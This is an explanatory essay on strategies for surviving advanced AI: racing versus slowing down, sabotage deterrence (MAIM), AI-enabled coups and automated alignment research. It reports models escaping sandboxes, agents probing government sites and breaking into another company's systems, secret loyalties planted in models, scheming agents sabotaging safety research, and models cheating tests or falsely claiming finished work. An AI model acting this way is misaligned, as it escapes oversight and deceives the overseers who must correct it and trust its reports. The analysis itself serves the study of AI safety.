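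Critch wants humanity to have ways of disabling hardware quickly, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, in case an AI escapes or a country builds one recklessly, but he objects to AI developers planning to use them themselves. A developer could instead demonstrate its most surprising systems to influential outsiders, who could then help to bring in regulation. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he describes a way that many institutions might together achieve what Yudkowsky expects of a single act, and admits that this would involve solving many coordination problems.

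Defenders of pivotal acts compare them to firefighting, since nobody votes on the method while the building burns. But the comparison holds only if everyone can see the danger. A company might be wrong to think that a rival was about to cause extinction, and it would be trusting its own new AI to attack other people's property. The weakness of Critch's alternative is that outsiders may see the evidence and do too little. A commenter on Critch's essay conceded a year later that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI work, though there was still no ban.

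### Does trying to win speed up the race?

Critch's point about companies also applies to states. When Aschenbrenner wrote, he thought the Chinese government had not yet grasped what was at stake, and he expected it to make extraordinary efforts once it did. An American project that openly sought dominance would be an effective way to make the stakes clear to Beijing. Aschenbrenner expects rising revenues and better models to do this anyway, and he may well be right. But a government that sees a profitable industry has less reason to panic or attempt sabotage than one that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent.

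The history of AI companies offers some evidence too. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to control advanced AI, and a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021. Both groups hoped their company would be a more careful leader, but they also added two competitors to the race. The newcomers don't deserve all the blame for the race, since Google and others had commercial reasons to build AI anyway. But the benefit of a careful company's safety research has to be weighed against the pressure the company puts on everyone else to move faster.

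### Would anyone spend the lead?

Two of Aschenbrenner's claims conflict. He wants the leader to spend months on safety, but he also thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI improves fast enough, which would make it harder for the leader to give up any of that time. On that view, a country that was eight months ahead and paused for six would be betting its survival on having estimated its lead correctly.

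The real lead is also much shorter than the two years Aschenbrenner would like. MIRI estimates it at about six months. He describes a decision the leaders might face, in which some safety measurements are ambiguous and a three-month delay would help, but intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. It is hard to be confident that anyone would choose the delay.

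A short lead may still be worth having. In his estimates for the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland puts the odds of avoiding an AI takeover higher if the leader uses some of its lead to work on safety than in a race at nearly full speed, but much lower than under a verified slowdown. On those estimates, a slowdown is still worth seeking, and a careful leader is a useful fallback if countries can't agree on one.

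### Could a lead overcome nuclear weapons?

Anyone who wanted to stop Chinese or Russian AI projects by force would have to deal with those countries' nuclear weapons. Pimpale explains that nuclear deterrence depends on leaders willing to retaliate, weapons that survive the first attack, and retaliation that does unacceptable damage. An attacker with a decisive advantage would have to remove at least one of these, perhaps by killing the leadership, finding every missile and submarine, or intercepting whatever the other side launched.

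Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could let a country overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent through better sensors, swarms of tiny drones and thousands of interceptors for each missile. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition whose military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead defeated Iraq in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and against a nuclear power even a few failures could kill millions of people.

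He also mentions that Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99% of about 300 Iranian missiles and drones in 2024. The same rate against 500 nuclear warheads would let five through on average. Even a defence with a 99.9% chance of stopping each warhead would have about a 61% chance of stopping all 500, if failures were independent.

How far ahead the leader gets depends on the pace of progress. If a rival is always six months behind, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's when AI capability doubles every year on some measure, and 64 times as capable when it doubles every month. Pimpale expects AI of the present kind to take months or years to go from human level to strongly superhuman, so several projects could improve at once without any getting far ahead. New weapons may also need physical experiments and time to be integrated with existing forces, and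 secrets can leak in the meantime.

A country may also be unwilling to use its advantage. In the early Cold War, some senior American officers favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could retaliate effectively. Pimpale quotes President Eisenhower's objection: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

Threatening to use a weapon might be enough if the leader could reveal it without making it useless. But some weapons work only as a surprise, so their owner would have to use them to gain anything. The owner would also want to act before a rival caught up. The period just before anyone had a secure advantage could therefore be especially dangerous.

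### What if a few people seize power?

If alignment succeeds and the AI does what its operators want, the main danger is the operators. Coups have usually needed many helpers, any of whom could refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could make those helpers unnecessary. A leader could replace them with AI systems loyal only to the leader. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model that others later use. Or a few officials could keep exclusive access to AI systems that are better than any human at hacking, planning and designing weapons.

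Forethought's newsletter on *AI-enabled coups* says that even established democracies are at risk, and that the people most likely to plot one are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. A careful company or a national project would put these same people in charge.

Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with perfectly obedient robot police and soldiers would never have to worry about a rebellion. But the same machines would be obedient in America too. He trusts American institutions partly because generals can refuse illegal orders, and the forces he describes would need far fewer people who could refuse. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups" inside the winning country, and add that an engineer or a hacker could make one possible by planting a back door.

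Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and giving several groups access to the strongest systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. That would be difficult if a national project had merged all the leading companies. Congress and allied governments could still oversee the project, but they would have no comparable AI of their own to help them check it.

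A human coup could also lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power with few people available to control it. If the AI were misaligned, it could keep the power for itself.

### Who controls a leading company?

A 2026 dispute gave some evidence of how much control a careful company keeps once a government wants its product. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. MeriTalk reports that President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk.

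The Pentagon had issued its two designations under separate laws, so the dispute went to two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief. A court in California blocked one designation in March and ruled in August that it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. An appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other. This left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies. In May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), two of the three appeals judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all.

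Despite the August ruling, a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, said on 3 September that Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk for the department and its contractors (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026).

Anthropic kept its limits, but they apply only to its own model, and the Pentagon can still look for a supplier that sets fewer. This weakens the hope that a careful company at the frontier can decide how governments use AI. It also shows some value in having several companies, because a government that owned its only supplier wouldn't have needed the supplier's consent.

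People who favour a national project can reply that elected leaders should decide how the military uses its tools, and that no army should depend on a model that its maker might quietly change. The second point is close to Davidson and colleagues' worry about secret loyalties. But a leader planning to stay in power illegally would also want mass surveillance, and a merged national project might leave no outside company to refuse it.

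The case is weaker evidence about superintelligence itself. The government pushed Anthropic out of defence work and didn't try to take it over. It might try to take the company over instead if it believed that Claude would determine who won the next war.

### Racing safely or not racing

Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued in 2025 that people concerned about AI safety had split into two camps. One wants to "race to superintelligence safely", usually because they think it is inevitable and would rather their own company or country built it. The other doesn't want anyone to race. Tegmark pointed out that both camps had signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, but that none of the heads of leading American AI companies would sign his institute's 2025 call for a prohibition. He also thought the racing camp tended to prefer voluntary commitments,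 while the other tended to prefer binding safety standards.

The division exposes a disagreement that the phrase "AI safety" can hide, but many people don't fit it. Plan A expects superintelligence to be built eventually and proposes an agreement to slow down first. Aschenbrenner wants to win first and then make an agreement. Signatures are also an imperfect guide to people's beliefs. Tegmark himself mentions an employee of a top company who would have signed if they hadn't feared the professional consequences.

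Anthropic is the most disputed case. Many critics put it in the racing camp because it builds some of the strongest models. A Convergence comparison of strategies instead lists it among the supporters of "cooperative development", in which national and international rules give trustworthy developers an advantage and many aligned systems share the work of defence. Both sides can cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued for export controls that could leave only the United States and its allies with the most powerful AI, and has since called for a coordinated slowdown. A company can race while asking for rules that would make everyone stop without contradicting itself, but outsiders can't tell how sincere the request is until its rivals accept.

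## Could the threat of sabotage keep rivals from racing?

If a country tries to reach superintelligence first, its rivals might sabotage the project rather than live under its power. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, builds a strategy on this threat. It argues that a state close to superintelligence threatens its rivals' survival whether it loses control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keeps control and can dominate everyone else. On this argument, rivals will threaten to disable the project, and a state that expects this won't make the attempt. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

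The threatened attacks range from quietly corrupting a training run to firing missiles at data centres. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that today's projects are easy targets because the data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, security at most companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The argument applies whoever is ahead. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt imagine China in the lead and ask how the United States might respond.

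### What states would have to do

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't expect the standoff to stay stable by itself. They want rivals to agree on an escalation ladder, which starts with minor sabotage and gives the other side chances to back down. They also want states to discuss which projects would provoke an attack, allow some inspection, and build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

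*Superintelligence Strategy* also advises states not to protect their data centres too well, because a project that nobody can sabotage leaves frightened rivals with fewer options short of war. Better cybersecurity suits almost every other strategy, but MAIM is an exception. The paper recommends enough security to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, but treats keeping out a superpower as much less important.

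In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a government "AI Manhattan Project" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Hendrycks and his co-authors oppose the idea, arguing that rivals would easily find the project's data centres and sabotage them. They add that many of the best researchers have family in rival countries or would fail a security clearance, and that the effort to keep out foreign spies would slow the project down.

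### Three claims and a 25% chance

Oscar Delaney of IAPS separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assumes for simplicity that the United States is ahead, and divides the prediction into three claims:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
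| If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three gives about 25%. The second claim requires attacks, so the 25% is mostly the chance of a conflict that ends in restraint. In the best case for deterrence, the United States would foresee the attacks and never race. Delaney also points out that the claims affect one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard.

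### Can rivals see how close a project is?

Satellites can find a large data centre, but the number of chips inside doesn't show how close its owner is to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose makers used far less money and hardware than American companies did. Its release in January 2025 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. A foreign government is also less able than the developers to judge their next model's capabilities.

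Hendrycks and his co-authors think that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is more hopeful, because states can get better at monitoring and sabotaging rival projects. Lax security already helps spies, though a company that expects sabotage has a strong reason to tighten its security.

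Whether to sabotage a rival depends heavily on good information. In an invented example, country A leads, and country B must decide whether to sabotage A's project. B's leaders rate the harm of being dominated at 100 and the harm from an attack, mainly the risk of retaliation, at 30. If an attack is sure to work, B should attack whenever it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that A is close to superintelligence.

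Suppose A is close in 100 of 1,000 such situations. B's spies raise the alarm in 80% of the cases where A is close and 20% of the cases where it isn't.

| | Spies raise the alarm | Spies report nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A is close (100 cases) | 80: B attacks in time | 20: B waits and is too late |
| A is not close (900 cases) | 180: B attacks too early | 720: B rightly waits |

After an alarm, the chance that A is close is 80 out of 260, or about 31%, so B attacks. Nearly 70% of B's attacks hit a project that was no immediate threat, and B still misses a fifth of the real bids for dominance. Arnold gives an example of each mistake. American officials could see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence, or they could fail to notice a powerful new kind of model.

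The result also depends on the stakes and the quality of the weapons. If B's leaders put the harm from domination at 2,000, they should attack when the chance that A is close is just 1.5%. That chance is 2.7% even when the spies report nothing, so B would attack in every case. If the harm is 100 and sabotage works only half the time, B has to be 60% sure that A is close before attacking. An alarm doesn't make B that sure, so B ignores it and is too late in all 100 cases where A is close. Inspections that caught 95% of the real bids and raised a false alarm only 2% of the time would cut the mistaken attacks from 180 to 18 and the missed bids from 20 to five.

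A can make the same calculation. It may hide its work or strike first because it fears that B will attack over a false alarm, and B may then hurry because it expects A to do one or the other.

### Can they stop it without a war?

The mildest attacks may not achieve much. If someone corrupts a model's training, developers can return to a saved copy. MIRI's essay notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. The essay adds that in the war games its author had seen, mutual sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never stopped them.

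Cutting off electricity isn't a sure method either. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) studied whether American authorities could shut down an AI that had escaped its operator's control. They found that on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when the grid connection failed. A foreign attacker would also face backup generators, although it could try to destroy them.

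Stronger attacks could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. The United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A missile strike would be more dangerous. Delaney notes that if China launched its long-range missiles at the United States, the Americans apparently couldn't know that they weren't nuclear. Strikes on data centres have a precedent, since Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but neither of the countries it hit has nuclear weapons.

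Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and be dangerously unstable. Milder threats such as hacking therefore matter most for stable deterrence, but better security would remove them.

A delay might still preserve the balance of power. If China is only months behind, delaying American AI by six months could let China catch up. But then two countries would be near the frontier, and either could lose control of its AI.

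In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether it is rational to give in to the threat. A country loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it might as well race. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country that races would lose more than its programme. It would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and by refusing to negotiate it would show hostile intentions and invite harsher attacks. This answer works only if rivals are prepared to punish the country as well as wreck its project, which brings back the danger of war.

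### Is there a clear line?

Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. He expects a recursion to take months to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and react. MIRI's essay replies that others think it could happen too fast for that, and that a line so close to superintelligence leaves little room for error.

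A country might also cross the line gradually. Its government could let AI's share of the research rise a little at a time, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. The United States has never specified how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has taken the grid down. Delaney adds that Russia doesn't know exactly which flight over NATO territory would get a plane shot down, but is still more cautious than it would be if NATO never fired. These are good examples of vague threats deterring hostile acts, but AI research is ordinary business that companies do every day for profit.

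### Would leaders believe the danger in time?

MAIM can work only if leaders believe, before superintelligence exists, that it would be decisive. In interviews for OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (*AI and International Security*, 2026) found no consensus among senior national security figures. One expert told them, "We don’t have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers.

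Chinese leaders may be no more alarmed. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he broadly agrees with them and expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps.

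Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies don't need to be convinced in advance, because they routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. They also point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But an agency can prepare an attack that its government would never be willing to order, especially against a nuclear power.

### How nuclear deterrence differs

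Much of the early criticism concerned the name's implied comparison with mutual assured destruction. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find that AI sabotage lacks or may lack them. The most important differences are in what each side can see and how sure it can be of the response.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by AI sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | A nuclear attack | A bid for superintelligence, with no obvious starting point |
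| Warning | Each side can see missiles coming | Rivals can see buildings but not ideas |
| Response | Near-certain devastation | Sabotage that may only cause a delay |
| Timing | After the attack | Before the danger has fully appeared |
| Source of stability | Weapons that the enemy can't destroy | AI projects that the enemy can destroy |

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics take the comparison too literally. They describe MAIM as preemption, like American efforts to stop Iran from building a bomb, so it doesn't depend on surviving an attack or knowing who carried it out. This answers several of Wildeford and Delaney's points but strengthens the objection from Mazarr and his RAND colleagues, who feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The Cold War was stable because neither side could gain from striking first, and each hid its submarines to preserve that stability. MAIM depends on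 both sides being able to strike first, so hiding a data centre would provoke the other side.

Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that the danger comes from the race and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They argue that states that fear domination will consider sabotage anyway, and would carry it out more carelessly without agreed steps and regular talks. This is a good argument for talking about escalation but a weaker one for leaving data centres exposed, because a country that does so relies on its rival's judgement as well as its own.

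### Victory, or more time?

A standing threat of sabotage doesn't provide existential security, because it has to work every time and gives every government a reason to look for a way around it. Hendrycks and Khoja don't claim it does. They want MAIM to hold off a dangerous race "for some years", until states can move to a system they can verify. They think the threat gives governments a motive to accept inspections, and that inspections backed by the threat could then support a treaty.

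MAIM is therefore a strategy for gaining time, and its value depends on how people use it. Delaney imagines the United States and China slowly developing AI together while each can still stop the other, much as in Plan A. Neither the threat nor the delay aligns an AI system, so somebody still has to solve alignment before the standoff fails.

According to Delaney, whether the delay is worth the risk depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much the delay would improve the chance of solving alignment, and how much worse it would be to share the future with China than to have America dominate it. People might accept the danger of a few missile strikes if they think alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause, but they have little reason to if they think it will probably go well anyway.

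### Earlier lines or tougher targets?

The proposed amendments would change the strategy in opposite ways. MIRI's essay proposes keeping the threat of sabotage but setting the trigger much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Rivals can see factories and data centres more easily than algorithms, and they would have more time to act. But states would have to give up some useful AI, and the policy would amount to using threats to enforce much of a ban.

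Mazarr would give up the threat of sabotage. In his strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely and try not to fall far behind. They would also disperse and protect their data centres and prepare society for AI-assisted attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a related RAND proposal, also aims to make the United States resilient without trying to win the race or slow it down.

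Whether data centres should be protected or left open to sabotage depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive and whether its makers could control it. Protection gives rival countries less reason to panic if progress is gradual and the systems stay under control. But it would also stop anyone else from intervening if one project pulled far ahead within months or lost control of what it built. Governments can't easily postpone this choice, because companies are already deciding where to build data centres and how well to defend them.

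## Can AI systems be relied on to solve the safety problem?

Most of the other strategies only provide more time to work out how to align a superintelligence. Somebody still has to do that work, and human researchers may be too few and too slow. Many people at AI companies therefore hope to hand most of it to AI, a strategy called automated alignment research. Developers would build systems that match human experts at research but can't yet overpower anyone. Those systems would help align slightly stronger ones, which would help align the next. Google's 2025 safety plan relies on the same idea.

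### The plan of 2024

*Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts written in April, reconstructs the strategy as it stood in mid-2024. Its author had helped to develop one part of it. The plan had three steps:

1. Buy time. Companies would promise in advance to stop, or to add safeguards, if tests showed that a model had become dangerous. A less attractive alternative was for one careful company to get many months ahead and spend the lead.
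2. Get useful research from AI that is capable but not yet too dangerous. Developers could improvise their methods of keeping it in line, because the methods only had to work on systems that made researchers two or three times as productive.
3. Turn that research into technical and political solutions for stronger systems.

The third step received the least thought, and many people hoped simply to improvise it when the time came.

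The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon, but that companies might accept conditional promises. It assumed that humans lacked the time or ability to solve alignment alone, and that fairly weak systems could do a lot of the work under methods that would fail on stronger ones. It also assumed that people could describe the problem precisely enough to hand it to AI, even if AI was good only at tasks whose results are easy to check. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because much of alignment may not consist of such tasks.

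Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had made a looser case in *Success without dignity* (2023). He thought the world had a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. Aligning roughly human-level AI might be easy, though it might also be extremely hard. If it was easy, safe systems could soon outnumber dangerous ones and do an enormous amount of safety research. They wouldn't have to keep pace with AI progress forever, because it might be enough to find one reliable method for aligning stronger systems, or to produce one demonstration of danger clear enough to make governments act.

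Part of this optimism came from how developers trained models at the time. The models learned mostly by predicting text and received only a little reinforcement learning, so they had few chances to learn that deceiving their supervisors could earn them reward. Karnofsky guessed that training would become less safe in this respect, and it has, because developers now use much more reinforcement learning.

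Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, gave a developer's version in 2024, in a three-chapter checklist. Bowman stressed that it didn't commit the company to anything. The first chapter is preparation, when the top priority is perhaps staying close to the frontier. The second is about "making the AI systems do our homework". By the end of it, the company must have either solved alignment completely or found another guarantee against a catastrophic loss of control, which would be almost as difficult. The third covers life with broadly superhuman AI and lists no tasks. Bowman hoped by then the company could leave the biggest decisions to institutions with democratic legitimacy.

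As a theory of victory, the checklist lacks an end state. One critic compared it to the joke business plan whose middle step is a row of question marks. Another reader complained that it named no research programme likely to produce a complete solution, and that handing everything to governments was not a clear way to finish.

That reader preferred the more modest target of AI that is no smarter than the best human experts but trustworthy enough for people to follow its advice on questions they couldn't check themselves. Developers would then wait at least three years before building anything much smarter. When asked how to make such a system trustworthy, the reader suggested a mixture of long shots and a huge amount of ordinary science, and admitted that this answer was unsatisfying.

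### What became of the plan

People tried to carry out the plan. Looking back after two years, *Have we already lost?* argues that the situation is much worse than it looked in 2024, but not lost.

The conditional commitments were particularly disappointing. They were meant to make a company halt when tests revealed a danger and let it continue when the fears proved exaggerated. But most companies adopted looser policies than Anthropic's original one, and many of those policies never mention withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since loosened its own policy too.

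Companies do sometimes pause training after a safety failure. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The company again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, agents had been examining government websites in unexpected ways. OpenAI then strengthened its containment and monitoring, as it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

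These pauses are evidence against the view that competition makes it impossible for a leading company to stop. But the September pause lasted only 11 days, and both pauses began after something had gone wrong. The 2024 plan called for tests to trigger a halt before an incident, and for the halt to last long enough for new research.

OpenAI has since moved closer to that idea. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It would like these documents to become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that industries such as aviation use, but calls this an aspiration. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules as well as a slowdown.

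Meanwhile, the time available has shrunk. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes people. It found that the length of tasks AI systems can complete kept growing exponentially through 2025, in line with the earlier trend. The retrospective concludes that nobody can rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028.

Ambitious alignment research hasn't made up for the lost time. In 2024, many people had hopes for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and for several more mathematical programmes. Work on them continues, but none has produced as big a breakthrough as its supporters wanted.

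However, everyday alignment methods worked for longer than some people expected. As of April, models were still bad at acting covertly without much prompting, and the reasoning they wrote out before answering was still honest enough to help people monitor them. The author had also seen no model with coherent long-term goals of its own and no deliberate sabotage of a company's work. This matters because the second step only needed methods that hold until AI can do serious research, not methods that work on a superintelligence. The evidence has looked weaker since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July.

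A commenter on the series objected that the whole field had never shared this plan. The commenter attributed it to people around Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and said others had worked to keep different plans viable. The objection is fair. MIRI and PauseAI want a halt because they don't trust this approach, so its setbacks don't count against their position.

Readers also disputed the author's claim that the safety community doesn't really exist outside Anthropic, pointing to the many groups working on policy, forecasting and public opinion. One reader conceded that technical research is different. Much of the worrying behaviour doesn't appear in small models, and the biggest companies don't publish everything they find, so outsiders may struggle to study it or may repeat work a company has already done.

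### How much research AI does now

The assumption that AI could do useful research has held up well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

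In September, Anthropic published a different measure, estimating that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models' ratings to make the estimate, so it was already relying on AI to judge AI's work.

Neither company's figures show how well AI does alignment research. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both tasks are easier to check than a judgement about whether a new model is safe. Success rates also don't reflect how serious the failures are. Code that doesn't run wastes a few hours, but if an agent writes a convincing, mistaken report that a model is harmless, nobody may notice the error until the model is in use.

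The agents are also expensive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers use as much as $23,000 worth a day, and that the company still regards humans as central to the work. A safety team that wanted to automate its research on the same scale would compete with the rest of the company for the computers that run the agents.

### Trusting a system to check its successor

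The most common objection is that the strategy is circular. If people need AI to determine whether AI is safe, they have to trust the first system before they can justify that trust. Anthropic researchers acknowledged in 2025 that misaligned models might sabotage safety research without anyone noticing, and that even if people solved alignment, they would probably not know for certain that they had.

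Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, describe the process as a chain. The researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute. Agent 0 and its human colleagues estimate the chance that Agent 1 is scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden aim. If the chance is low enough, Agent 1 joins the team that assesses Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. The chain can fail in three ways:

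- An early agent is scheming and sabotages the research.
- The team finds no way to align the next agent, but knows that it has failed.
- The team makes a mistake that nobody notices and declares a dangerous agent safe.

Of the three failures, only the second is survivable, provided the company is willing to stop. After either of the others, every later assessment depends on the agent that got past the checks.

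Supporters reply that each step can be small. Agent 1 would be only slightly more capable than Agent 0, so most of the methods that worked on Agent 0 should still work, and Agent 0 should be able to understand most of what Agent 1 does. Carlsmith adds that a first success would provide a capable, safe assistant for the next step and evidence that the general approach works.

The benefit of small steps depends on how quickly the risk falls as the steps get smaller. Suppose a single jump from a trusted system to superintelligence has a 40% chance of a fatal mistake, and developers split it into ten equal steps. If the risk is proportional to the size of the step, each step has a 4% risk and the chance of surviving all ten is 66%, hardly better than the 60% chance of surviving the single jump. If the risk is proportional to the square of the size, each step has a 0.4% risk and the chance of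 surviving all ten is 96%. The reply therefore works only if halving a step's size cuts its risk by much more than half.

That may be true of gradual changes, such as a model becoming somewhat better at mathematics. It is less likely to be true of thresholds. Even if progress is divided into smaller steps, at some point a system becomes able for the first time to hide its intentions from its testers, or to seize power if it wants to.

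Carlsmith calls this the problem of "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can test a system only where misbehaviour would be harmless, and then have to rely on it where misbehaviour could be catastrophic. People sometimes succeed at this. You can be confident that a close friend wouldn't kill you, even though the friend has never had a good opportunity, and engineers landed people on the Moon at the first attempt. But an AI system may recognise the tests, and people lack the lifetime of experience with such minds that they have with human ones.

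### Research that nobody can grade

The strategy could fail even if every system involved were honest. The fullest discussion, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides research into three kinds according to how people judge the results.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | The score goes up or it doesn't | Reducing how often a model cheats on a test |
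| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out when models pretend to share their developers' aims |
| Conceptual research | People think about it and argue | Deciding whether good behaviour in tests will last once a model could seize power |

The first kind is the easiest to automate. AI agents already work to improve a measure called "performance gap recovered", which shows how well a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. For example, the supervisor might score 60%, while the stronger model could reach 90% with perfect teaching. If the model reaches 81% with the weak supervisor, the method has recovered 70% of the gap. Agents can try thousands of variations and keep whatever raises the figure. But somebody has to decide whether a higher figure is evidence that a method would work for supervising a superintelligence.

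People are also fairly good at judging normal science, which includes much of alignment research. Conceptual research is harder to judge, since philosophers and political theorists have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good, so it isn't clear whose standards an automated researcher should meet.

A reader of the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected more generally that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating the latter. People can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by revenue or by the world's output of chips and electricity, and a company can retry a failed experiment. Success in alignment depends on human judgement, and a big enough failure would leave no chance to try again.

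Bowkis and colleagues explain why AI might be especially prone to mistakes that nobody catches. Developers train models to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Models also make errors that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers would also have to check far more work than a human team could produce, and later arguments might use concepts that no human understands.

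Current models already overstate what they have done. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. People can catch most of this today because they know the tasks are impossible.

Results can also be hard to combine, even when each one is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new system is safe but all rely on the same theory of why AI systems behave as they do. Suppose, for example, that people start with a 50% chance that a system is scheming and run ten tests. An honest system passes every test, and a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent and the system passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets every scheming system pass, the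 chance falls only to about 9%, some ninety times higher. Copies of one AI model are likely to produce tests with shared flaws because they have the same training and the same blind spots.

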